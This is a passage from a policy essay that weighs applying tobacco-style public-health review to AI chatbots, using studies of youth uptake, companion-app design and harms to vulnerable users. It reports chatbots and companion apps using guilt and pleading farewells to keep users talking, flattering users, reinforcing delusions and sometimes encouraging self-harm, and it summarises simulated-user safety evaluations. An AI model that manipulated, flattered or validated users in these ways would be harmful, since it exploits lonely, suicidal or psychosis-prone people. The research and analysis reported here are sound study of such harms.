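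Suppose the chatbot has up to a 40% chance of taking away as many as 4,000 healthy years, and at least a 60% chance of adding 1,000 or more. Weighted by probability, the harm could be as high as 1,600 years and the gain as low as 600, so the regulator would refuse the application even though its best single estimate of the net effect was positive. The maker could change that result by doing better studies to narrow the estimates. This seems a reasonable incentive when the maker has the burden of proof.

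In its first few authorizations, for smokeless, heated and reduced-nicotine products, the FDA acknowledged that each decision might harm public health overall. But according to Lindblom, it never compared the size and likelihood of that harm with those of the expected gain.

### Units for loneliness and dependence

Lindblom mentions three units for this kind of comparison: deaths, life years and quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1 quality-adjusted life year, and a year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8. The "healthy years" in both examples are counted this way.

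Deaths and life years would be the easiest measures to apply to chatbots, but they would capture suicides and little else. Loneliness and dependence would count only if they shortened someone's life. Quality-adjusted life years can include both harms directly. If dependence on a chatbot lowers a person's quality of life by 4% for six months, that person loses 0.02 healthy years, the figure in the example.

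The 4% is hard to determine. Researchers often get such figures from a standard questionnaire. A common one, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It doesn't ask about loneliness, so a chatbot that made people less lonely without changing any of those answers would appear to have no effect.

Another method is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who would value 10 years of dependence on a chatbot and 9.6 years in full health equally has put the loss at 4%. A regulator could commission such a survey for both loneliness and dependence. Borrowing an existing figure would be quicker, and for depression it would probably work, since depression is the same illness whether or not a chatbot contributed to it. Using the figure for alcohol dependence to estimate the harm of chatbot dependence would be little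 better than a guess, because that figure partly reflects the effects of being drunk.

The regulator would have to avoid counting the same suffering twice, whatever method it used. A lonely teenager may use a chatbot for six hours a day, sleep badly and become depressed. Adding separate losses for loneliness, dependence and depression would exaggerate the harm, and adding separate gains would exaggerate the benefit for someone who recovered. Measuring each person's overall quality of life, with and without the chatbot, avoids most of this double counting.

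Lindblom argues that under the tobacco standard, the FDA may consider costs, jobs or consumer choice only where they affect health. For example, if an expensive rule raised the price of cigarettes, the higher price would count because it makes people smoke less.

For a companion chatbot this restriction may be tolerable, since most of the claimed benefits concern well-being. For a general-purpose chatbot it would be severe, because the test would count any harm to a user's mental health but not the benefit of helping the same person write code or finish a tax return. A legislature could add non-health benefits to the test, but it would then have to decide how many hours of saved work are worth one healthy year.

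### When a good total hides a harmed group

Suppose that 500,000 of the ten million chatbot users were already in serious distress, and that 80 of the 100 deaths and half of the dependence occur among them. If they benefit as often as everyone else, they gain 500 healthy years and lose 6,000, for a net loss of 5,500. The other 9.5 million users gain a net 6,500. The total is still +1,000, and someone who saw only that number would not know that the chatbot was seriously harming people who were already unwell.

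Lindblom's view that only the total counts rests largely on the wording of the 2009 Act, which never mentions health disparities or people with mental illness. The Act mentions young people more than sixty times, but well over half of those references are in the congressional findings, which Lindblom thinks were included mainly to help defend the FDA's revived 1996 rule on sales to children. The drafting history also supports this reading. In 2008 a House committee described the bill's overall intent as reducing the number of children and adolescents who smoke. In 2009 it changed this to protecting public health, and listed reducing youth smoking as one way to do so.

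Even with equal weights, a teenager and a 60-year-old do not count the same in practice. Lindblom notes that keeping a young person from a lifetime of smoking saves far more healthy years than persuading an older smoker to quit. A chatbot-related death at 15 would likewise take away more years of life than one at 50.

The FDA has often gone further than this. Lindblom cites statements from 2018 in which the agency's commissioner put preventing youth uptake ahead of reducing adult use, and Hull's memo on Juul called it a central priority. But that emphasis may be weakening. In May, Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that looser FDA regulation could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches to market. In August, an appeals court overturned FDA decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavored vaping products. The court found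 that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban", according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). The next month, the FDA (2026) announced that it was considering changes to how it reviews applications. If extra protection for young people depends on agency policy rather than the statute, a new policy or a court ruling can remove it.

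There is an ethical case for putting that protection in the law. Lindblom compares three approaches. The goal of utilitarianism is the greatest total good, so it fits a simple sum. Bioethics adds duties to avoid causing harm, to be fair and to respect people's choices, and these can conflict with the total. In public health ethics, overall health comes first, but narrowing unfair gaps between groups is also a goal. None of the three includes a clear way to settle a conflict, for example when a policy improves health overall by causing new harm to people who are already vulnerable.

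Tobacco regulators face this conflict less often than one might expect, because poorer and less educated people smoke more, so a measure that reduces smoking in the whole population usually helps them most. Chatbot regulators can't count on this, since the people most at risk may be a small minority of users.

Even a plain sum gives distressed users some protection. If the company could keep the chatbot away from the 500,000 distressed users without affecting anyone else, the total would rise from 1,000 healthy years to 6,500. Lindblom argues that the FDA cannot call a decision "appropriate" if a readily available restriction would reduce the risk without reducing the expected gain. The decision is harder when a safeguard makes other users worse off, as when an identity check puts off people who would have benefited. Under a sum, the safeguard is worth having only if those users lose fewer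 than 5,500 healthy years.

A legislature that wanted to protect the vulnerable group more could give it extra weight. In the chatbot example, counting that group's net loss 1.2 times would make the product fail. In the tobacco example, if none of the starters go on to smoke, the regulator could count young people's losses almost five times and the e-cigarette would still pass. The choice of weight therefore matters most when the total is close to zero, and no study can determine what the weight should be.

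The regulator could avoid choosing a weight by vetoing any product that left a protected group worse off, however much it helped everyone else. A strict veto protecting young non-users would keep nearly every e-cigarette off the market, including those that save many smokers' lives, because some teenagers will always try them. The law would also have to name the protected groups in advance, since anyone can find a group that loses by defining it narrowly enough.

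A cap is a milder kind of veto. The law could require a positive total and also set a maximum rate of serious harm for a few named groups, such as minors or people with a history of psychosis. A regulator could enforce the cap without converting loneliness into healthy years, though it would still need good data on rare harms. For chatbots, adding a cap is probably more workable than using the total alone, which may be too close to zero to give a clear answer. But the legislature would have to write the cap into the statute. If it copied the tobacco wording, on Lindblom's reading the regulator would have to judge the product by its total.

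## Uptake by people who would not otherwise use the product

In the invented e-cigarette example, all of the harm fell on young people who would otherwise have used no nicotine. The FDA estimates how many such people a real product attracts by using national student surveys, cohort studies that follow the same people for years, and tests of the product's appeal before it goes on sale.

### The rise and fall of youth vaping

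The main American source is the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which began in 1999. Its key question is "During the past 30 days, on how many days did you use e-cigarettes?" Students who answer one or more count as current users, whether they vaped once or every day.

By this measure, vaping among high school students rose from about 1.5% in 2011, according to *From safer alternative to public health crisis*, to 27.5% in 2019. It fell to 19.6% in 2020 and 11.3% in 2021, rose to 14.1% in 2022, and fell to 7.8% in 2024 and 7.1% in 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Formalizes a Flavor-Specific PMTA Framework as Youth Vaping Continues to Decline* (2026). For middle and high school students together, FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* puts vaping at 5.2% and cigarette smoking at 1.4% in 2025.

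The decline in youth vaping has slowed. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes that the overall rate did not fall significantly between 2024 and 2025. A second national survey, Monitoring the Future, also found nicotine vaping stable in 2025, according to NIDA's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*. Its rates look higher partly because it counts anyone who vaped in the past year. Among 12th graders, the rate was 20%, according to TUN's *Teen Drug Use in U.S. Stays Near Record Lows, Survey Finds*.

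It is hard to say how much of the fall regulators caused, because several possible causes came within a few years of each other. Kasza, Goniewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Vaping and smoking trajectories among youth and adults in the United States*, list flavor restrictions, a higher legal age for buying tobacco, changes in marketing, an outbreak of lung injuries that frightened people, and a pandemic that kept teenagers away from their friends.

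The survey has weaknesses. It reached 23,630 students in 2025, but only 36.0% of the schools took part, and 82.6% of the students in those schools, according to Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*. So about 30% of the intended sample answered. Estimates of the share of young vapers who use e-cigarettes every day also differ. Seaman Jones and colleagues put it at 27.5%, while Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy*, puts it at 35.4%, up from 9.4% in 2014. Both used the 2025 survey data, so the difference presumably comes from how they counted daily use.

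People can also read the same numbers differently. Glantz stresses that the share of students using nicotine pouches doubled between 2021 and 2025, from 0.8% to 1.7%, while the FDA stresses that it stayed low and was stable from 2024 to 2025. Both statements are true, but the FDA has not said how large a rise would lead it to withdraw Zyn's authorization.

### Following individuals and testing appeal

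A yearly survey reaches different students each time, so it can't show which non-users started. The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health study interviews the same people repeatedly. Kasza and colleagues used it to compare people aged 12 to 17 in 2014 with people that age in 2019, following each group for about three years. They counted anyone who vaped on at least 20 of the past 30 days as a frequent user.

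Among those who had never vaped, the share who tried it fell from 27% in the first group to 17% in the second. But by the study's population estimates, the share of these new starters who were vaping frequently at the end rose from about 7% to 15%. A regulator who looked only at the number who had tried vaping would have missed this increase.

The study also found that the share of frequent young vapers who were still vaping frequently at both later interviews rose from 13% to 51%. The 13% represents 3 of 23 teenagers, and its confidence interval is 1% to 69%, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

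About 1.6 million of the young people followed from 2019 were vaping frequently in 2022. Among adults who had both smoked and frequently vaped in 2019, 1.6 million had stopped smoking by 2022. The two figures match by coincidence and shouldn't be compared as harm and benefit, because only about a third of the young people had never vaped in 2019, and some of the adults would have quit smoking anyway.

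Surveys and cohort studies measure the uptake of products already on sale. For a new product, the maker can run a perception and intention study, which the FDA (2022) describes as a way to learn how people see a product, whether they understand its label and whether they intend to use it. The FDA's March 2026 draft guidance on flavors also suggests blinded sensory panels, in which people compare a proposed flavor with familiar ones without vaping. Companies could recruit adults aged 18 to 21 as stand-ins for minors.

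These tests are quick, but they predict behavior poorly. For example, far more adolescents expressed some intention to try Juul than had used it recently. Intentions may still help rank products by appeal, even if they can't predict the number of users.

### Does vaping lead to smoking?

In Britain, the share of young never-smokers who had tried vaping rose from 3.8% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2023, according to *Young people’s smoking and vaping behaviour*. By then, most young people who had tried vaping had never smoked. If many of them go on to cigarettes, an e-cigarette can do far more harm than its toxicity alone would.

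Begh, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, describe competing hypotheses about how vaping and smoking are related. The gateway hypothesis is that vaping causes some young people to smoke, and the diversion hypothesis is that it keeps some of them from smoking. The common liability hypothesis is that vaping has no effect on smoking, and that the same traits or circumstances lead people to both.

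The argument that vaping is a gateway to smoking rests on studies of individuals. *Vaping and harm in young people* (Golder, Hartwell and colleagues, 2025) collected 56 reviews, 21 of which covered the start of smoking. All 21 found that young people who vaped were more likely to smoke later, and most estimated about a threefold increase. Golder and colleagues think this supports a causal link. But the 21 reviews drew on only 90 different studies, many of which appeared in several reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Golder and colleagues also rated 39 of the 56 reviews as critically low in quality.

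Shared risk factors alone could produce a threefold difference in later smoking. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 like taking risks. Of these, 60% vape and 30% later smoke. Of the other 800, 5% vape and 5% later smoke. Within each group, vapers and non-vapers are equally likely to smoke later. Overall, 38 of the 160 vapers (24%) become smokers, compared with 62 of the 840 non-vapers (7%). Vapers are more than three times as likely to smoke, although vaping has no effect on anyone. Researchers can adjust for risk-taking if they measure it well, but the studies in these reviews mostly adjusted for sex, age and social class.

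A randomized trial could settle whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke, but it would mean assigning some of them to vape, as National Elf Service's *Is vaping really a gateway to smoking?* explains. Researchers have instead studied how smoking changes across whole populations when e-cigarettes become easier or harder to get. Begh and colleagues found 21 such studies. In 12 of them, easier access was associated with significantly less youth smoking. One study found that each extra dollar of e-cigarette tax raised recent smoking among 18- to 25-year-olds by 3.7 percentage points. Two studies, both with a critical risk of bias, found that easier access was associated with significantly more youth smoking. Begh and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence in both directions as very low.

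Glantz (2025), in *The evidence for the ecig gateway to smoking keeps piling up*, calls Begh and colleagues e-cigarette advocates and objects that they did not combine the results into one estimate. Begh and colleagues had already explained in the review that the studies differed too much to pool. A large gateway effect looks unlikely. More than a quarter of high school students vaped in 2019, so a large effect should have produced a visible rise in smoking within a few years, and none appeared. A smaller effect remains possible, because smoking might have fallen even faster without e-cigarettes.

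Studies of companion chatbots have the same problem. Lonely teenagers may be more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to become depressed, so a higher rate of depression among users would not show that the chatbot caused it.

### Who is a non-user of chatbots?

A tobacco regulator can usually tell who has never used nicotine. For chatbots, the line is much harder to draw. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief that calls for review of AI companions before sale, cites a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey on AI companions and a global survey on emotional support. With the Elon University survey described earlier, the figures look like this:

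| Survey | People surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2025 | US teenagers | Using chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever using an AI "companion" | 72% |
| Same survey | Same | Regular use | 52% |
| Same survey | Same | Use for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| Global survey, June 2025 | People in many countries | Using AI for emotional support | 70.5% |
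| Edison Research, March 2026 | Americans | Using AI chat weekly | 52% |
| Elon University, September 2026 | US adult internet users | Engaging socially or emotionally with AI | 27% |

More teenagers had used a companion than used chatbots at all, even though companions are supposed to be one type of chatbot. The most likely explanation is the survey wording, since Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever used a companion, and many teenagers may have included ChatGPT. Bernstein describes the survey's 33% as teenagers who use AI for emotional support, friendship and intimate relationships, but the category also included role-playing and "conversation practice", so a teenager rehearsing how to ask someone to a dance would count.

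Defining a non-user as someone who has never used any chatbot would miss the change that matters most, which is existing users starting to use chatbots in new ways. A student who asks a chatbot for help with algebra in September might tell it about a breakup in January, without downloading anything. Under that definition, a new companion app could also cause hardly any uptake among teenagers, because most of them already use chatbots.

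A better definition would count people who use chatbots only for tasks as non-users of companionship. Researchers could follow them as tobacco researchers follow people who have never vaped, and ask on how many of the past 30 days they talked to a chatbot for company or emotional support. The questions would have to cover specific conversations, since users of Character.AI often described companionship while giving another main reason for using the app. Chatbot companies could also measure the shift from tasks to companionship using their own conversation records, which are more reliable than a teenager's memory but much more private.

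The regulator would still have to subtract people who would otherwise have started using a rival product. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. With so many apps available, almost any developer could argue that its users would otherwise have picked another one. All of the developers could make that argument, so the regulator would also need an estimate for the category as a whole.

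### Design features as the counterpart of flavors

Flavors attract young people to e-cigarettes and may help keep them vaping. In 2025, 89.4% of students who vaped used a flavor other than tobacco, most often fruit. Young people who used fruit, candy and similar flavors had nearly four times the odds of still vaping six months later, compared with those who used only tobacco, menthol, mint or unflavored products, according to figures from the FDA's draft guidance reported in the National Law Review. The closest equivalents of flavors in a companion app are its characters, games, erotic content and ways of keeping a conversation going.

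Rauh and colleagues examined these features in November 2025. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five most-used apps built to simulate relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and paid use of each app, then returned after 4 and 25 hours away. Other team members watched recordings of these sessions and noted each "dark pattern", an interface design that steers users toward choices that benefit the company at their expense.

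They recorded 276 dark patterns, and all five apps had many. A large share concerned money, such as a big "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" to decline. These may be unfair to customers, but they are little help in predicting whether a teenager will become attached to a character.

Other features bear more directly on uptake:

- Linky, Paradot and Replika track the user's "relationship" with a character through levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". All three also give daily rewards for opening the app.
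- Linky has slot-machine games and accounted for 24 of the 32 notes on erotic or objectifying content. Replika had none.
- All five apps present characters as human-like. The researchers made 171 notes of this kind, most often about characters who claimed feelings or desires.
- When the researcher announced a plan to unsubscribe and delete the app, most characters expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

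The audit shows what a new user would encounter, but it did not measure how anyone responded. The counts also depend partly on how many screens an app has. They can't show that Replika, with 51 notes on human-like design, is more attractive or more habit-forming than Linky, with 18.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested one feature more directly. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in short chats with six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, then recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' well-being, had no such replies, so an app can offer companionship without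 them.

Users encounter manipulative farewells in fewer than 37.4% of conversations, because most people leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2%. If those rates held for the five apps, a manipulative farewell would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The heaviest users would probably see them more often, because they say goodbye more.

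To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The software replied in one of six ways, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
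| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies make people leave later. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity kept people chatting longer after the hint. Anger led people to send more messages but did not explain the extra time. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants said again that they wanted to leave.

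But the largest effect was less than a minute and a half, in a single paid session with adults whose average age was 42. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so the replies could reduce use over several months. These results also don't show how the replies affect a teenager who hears them every night.

Unlike a mango flavor, which can attract someone who has never vaped, a chatbot's plea not to leave reaches only people who already use the app. Its nearest tobacco counterpart is probably the nicotine salt that Juul popularized, which made high doses easier to inhale. A regulator would want to test personas and erotic content mainly for whom they attract, and pleas and daily rewards mainly for how long people stay. The second test is fairly easy because a company can turn a feature off for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone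 else.

### Can anyone measure dependence on a chatbot?

Nicotine is a drug with known effects on the brain, and researchers can measure how much of it reaches a person's blood. They can use that measurement to check a questionnaire about dependence, because people who report strong dependence should also tend to take in more nicotine. Chatbots deliver no drug, so researchers have no comparable measurement to check answers against.

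Even the proposed mechanism is disputed. Bernstein writes that companies use addictive techniques that trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. De Freitas and colleagues think companion apps may not depend on dopamine-driven rewards and can instead prolong use through emotional pressure. None of them measured brain activity.

Frequency of use, the usual stand-in for dependence in tobacco surveys, is a poor measure of dependence on chatbots. A teenager who vapes every day is probably dependent on nicotine, but one who uses a chatbot every day may be doing so only because they have a lot of homework.

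Questionnaires on chatbot dependence are new, and researchers have not agreed on a standard one. Borrowing questions from tobacco research can mislead. For example, distress when the product is unavailable is a reasonable sign of nicotine withdrawal. But De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief, which could be a symptom of dependence or the kind of grief people feel when they lose a friend.

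A single score could also mix different problems. Rauh and colleagues cite research by Shen and colleagues that separates addiction to escapist role-play from addiction to a simulated companion. A programmer who can't work without a chatbot might score as high as someone with either addiction. Before a regulator relied on a scale, researchers would need to show that people get similar scores when they retake it and that high scores match clinicians' judgments. They would also need to show that high scores predict later trouble, such as lost sleep, better than hours of use do.

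The cutoff for dependence would greatly affect the result. In the invented chatbot example, 2% of users became dependent and the product passed with a net gain of 1,000 healthy years. If a stricter definition halved that 2%, and the health loss per dependent user stayed the same, the net gain would triple to 3,000 years with no change in anyone's behavior.

Uptake by new users reduces public health only if use harms them. Nicotine almost certainly harms a teenager who would otherwise have used nothing, since they gain little and risk years of dependence. The effect of chatbots on new users is unsettled, and a lonely student who starts confiding in one could end up better or worse off. Bernstein cites research that found some benefits from moderate use but more loneliness with heavy, long-term use.

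If a chatbot law copied section 910(c), a regulator that followed tobacco practice would probably count each new user as a loss. It would make more sense to count people who move into heavy social use separately, especially minors, and not to treat lighter use as harmful until studies show that it is.

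## Harm to children and other vulnerable users

The harms behind the best-known lawsuits, such as suicides and delusions, affect a small share of chatbot users, so a regulator would have to look for them group by group.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. It now has more than a billion.

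| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People per billion users, at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The last column is an extrapolation, because OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares. The benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) measures how well models respond to people rather than how many people are in trouble.

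These shares are rough even for 2025. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and the company's software catches 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people, so most of those flagged have no such signs.

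A weekly share is also a poor guide to the yearly share, which would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week and 7.8% if different people did each week.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anything. If 1% of adults plan a suicide at some point in a year, and each does so for eight weeks, then about 0.15% are planning one in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure without any effect from the chatbot. The real background rate could be higher or lower. People in crisis may also seek out a chatbot, which would raise the share among users, or hide their plans from it, which would lower the share that OpenAI can detect.

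The estimates are more useful as a measure of exposure. If ChatGPT responded dangerously to 1% of 1.5 million people a week, that would be 15,000 people.

### Minors

Children are still learning how to make friends, handle rejection and judge what they hear. The usual worry is that a chatbot that agrees with them and never gets tired of them could replace that practice. According to Bernard and Hendrix, state attorneys general allege in suits against OpenAI that the company used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence, and the suits also raise harm to critical thinking.

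There is very little direct evidence on how chatbots affect child development. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a child who started using it at 10 is now about 14, and no study has been able to follow such children into adulthood. Surveys can show how many teenagers use chatbots but not how that use affects them. The experiment on manipulative farewells, described earlier, tested adults. Researchers can now test whether a product does what its maker promises parents.

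OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It switches on when a user gives an age under 18 or the company's software estimates that the user is under 18. It includes parental controls, alerts, and limits on how humanlike the chatbot can act. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky supported a distinct mode for minors but asked for evidence that the safeguards work.

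Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that published their article, then ran its own test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent got no alert.

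OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense answered that it had kept some accounts linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links a child's account on the night they become worried may hear nothing until the next day. About a dozen test accounts are enough to show that alerts can fail, but not how often they fail for real families.

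In its first report on teenage use, OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This is reassuring about the typical teenager, but a regulator would most want to know about the heaviest users, and 2% of every 10 million teenage users is 200,000 people.

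OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a reminder to take a break. The company takes this as a sign that its measures work. But some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group that got no reminder.

### People with suicidal thoughts

People sometimes tell a chatbot what they won't tell anyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend before she died. A chatbot could persuade such a user to get help, but it could also agree that things are hopeless, give information about methods, or replace a person who would have stepped in.

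The broadest test of what chatbots do in these conversations comes from Singapore's media and technology regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, wrote profiles of six fictional people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. A language model played each of them in 20-turn chats at two stages of crisis. At the first stage, ideation, the person had thoughts of suicide but no plan, and at the second they had a plan with a method or a time.

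The researchers ran 960 chats on six products through their public interfaces, including chats with three characters on Character.AI. They then used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to check every reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

| Product | Chats with five or more instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
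| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Some products behaved worse as the danger rose. Replika averaged 6 instances of harmful behavior per chat at the ideation stage and 18 at the planning stage. Grok reached the threshold of five in all its planning chats. GPT-5.5 improved, with its average falling from 3.0 instances to 1.3. With the teenage characters at the ideation stage, companion apps averaged 10.6 instances and general-purpose chatbots 4.2.

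Chatbots that recognized a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of its chats but still had one of the worst records. The companion apps often responded without judgment but referred users to crisis help only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose products.

The gap between Claude and Character.AI is too wide for small scoring errors to explain, but the exact rates are less reliable. The users were simulated, and the judge came from the same company as one of the safest products. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors but not the judge's verdicts on the chats. Two of the six rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. That behavior also rose more than any other in the companion apps between the two stages, from 2.0 to 5.8 instances per chat. The products have probably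 changed since the researchers tested them between May and July.

Records of real conversations show a similar mixture of good and bad replies. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings about two-thirds of the time. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. All of these users came forward because a chatbot had harmed them or a relative, so the rates don't apply to users in general.

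OpenAI's test scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its October 2025 model gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because its models handled them badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News nonetheless took the score to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The true failure rate is probably lower, but failure is hard to define, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

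A larger simulation, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios covering suicide, psychosis and four other conditions. The researchers ran each scenario on four models, and a fifth model classified 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely. But the users' messages were scripted to follow a worsening illness, so the simulated users could not calm down after a good reply, as a real person might have. The fifth model also judged each reply without seeing the conversation that led up to it. The study is therefore good for finding kinds of failure, but not for estimating the rate of harm.

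### People prone to psychosis or mania

Most explanations of how a chatbot could reinforce a delusion start with flattery. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace the flattery to training, in which people score a model's replies and developers adjust the model to earn higher scores. People like to hear that they are right, so this training makes the model more likely to agree with them. The paper's title refers to the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

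Dohnány and colleagues think something similar can happen with a chatbot. A person might mention a suspicion that coworkers are plotting against them. The chatbot responds fluently and confidently, as if the suspicion were reasonable, and the person becomes surer of it. Their next messages express the suspicion more strongly, and because a chatbot adapts to what is already in the conversation, its replies do too. People with psychosis may be especially exposed because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Many are also isolated, so they have fewer friends to disagree with them.

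To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model can take part in such a loop, but not that people do, since no person was involved and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics.

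Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 real users, some through their own survey and some through a nonprofit for people who say AI has harmed them. They defined 28 features to look for, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used a language model to label every message. On a sample of 560 labels, the model matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time.

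The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. One person who started by writing fiction came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

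These logs are the closest view yet of how such episodes unfold. They support part of the feedback account, because the chatbots affirmed delusions and responded to affection with affection. But the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study can't show how often delusions develop or whether chatbots flatter other users less. The link between romance and long conversations may exist because people who are already attached both write romantic messages and keep talking. Some of the numbers are also questionable, since the paper puts the share of violent messages that the chatbot encouraged at 33% in one place and 17% in another.

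Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These notes come from clinicians rather than from volunteers who already blame a chatbot. But psychiatrists have long known that patients build new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper described a patient who believed that a machine was controlling her through invisible wires. Some people who now have delusions about ChatGPT would probably have had delusions about something else. It is still unclear whether a chatbot's replies make an episode start earlier, last longer or become more dangerous.

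### Isolated people

A lonely person can get company from a chatbot without risking rejection or having to consider anyone else's needs. Dohnány and colleagues worry that people, particularly those with social anxiety, will find relief in talking to the chatbot, see other people less, and so lose the practice that would make socializing easier. Some companion apps send pleading messages to users who try to leave, which could strengthen the effect.

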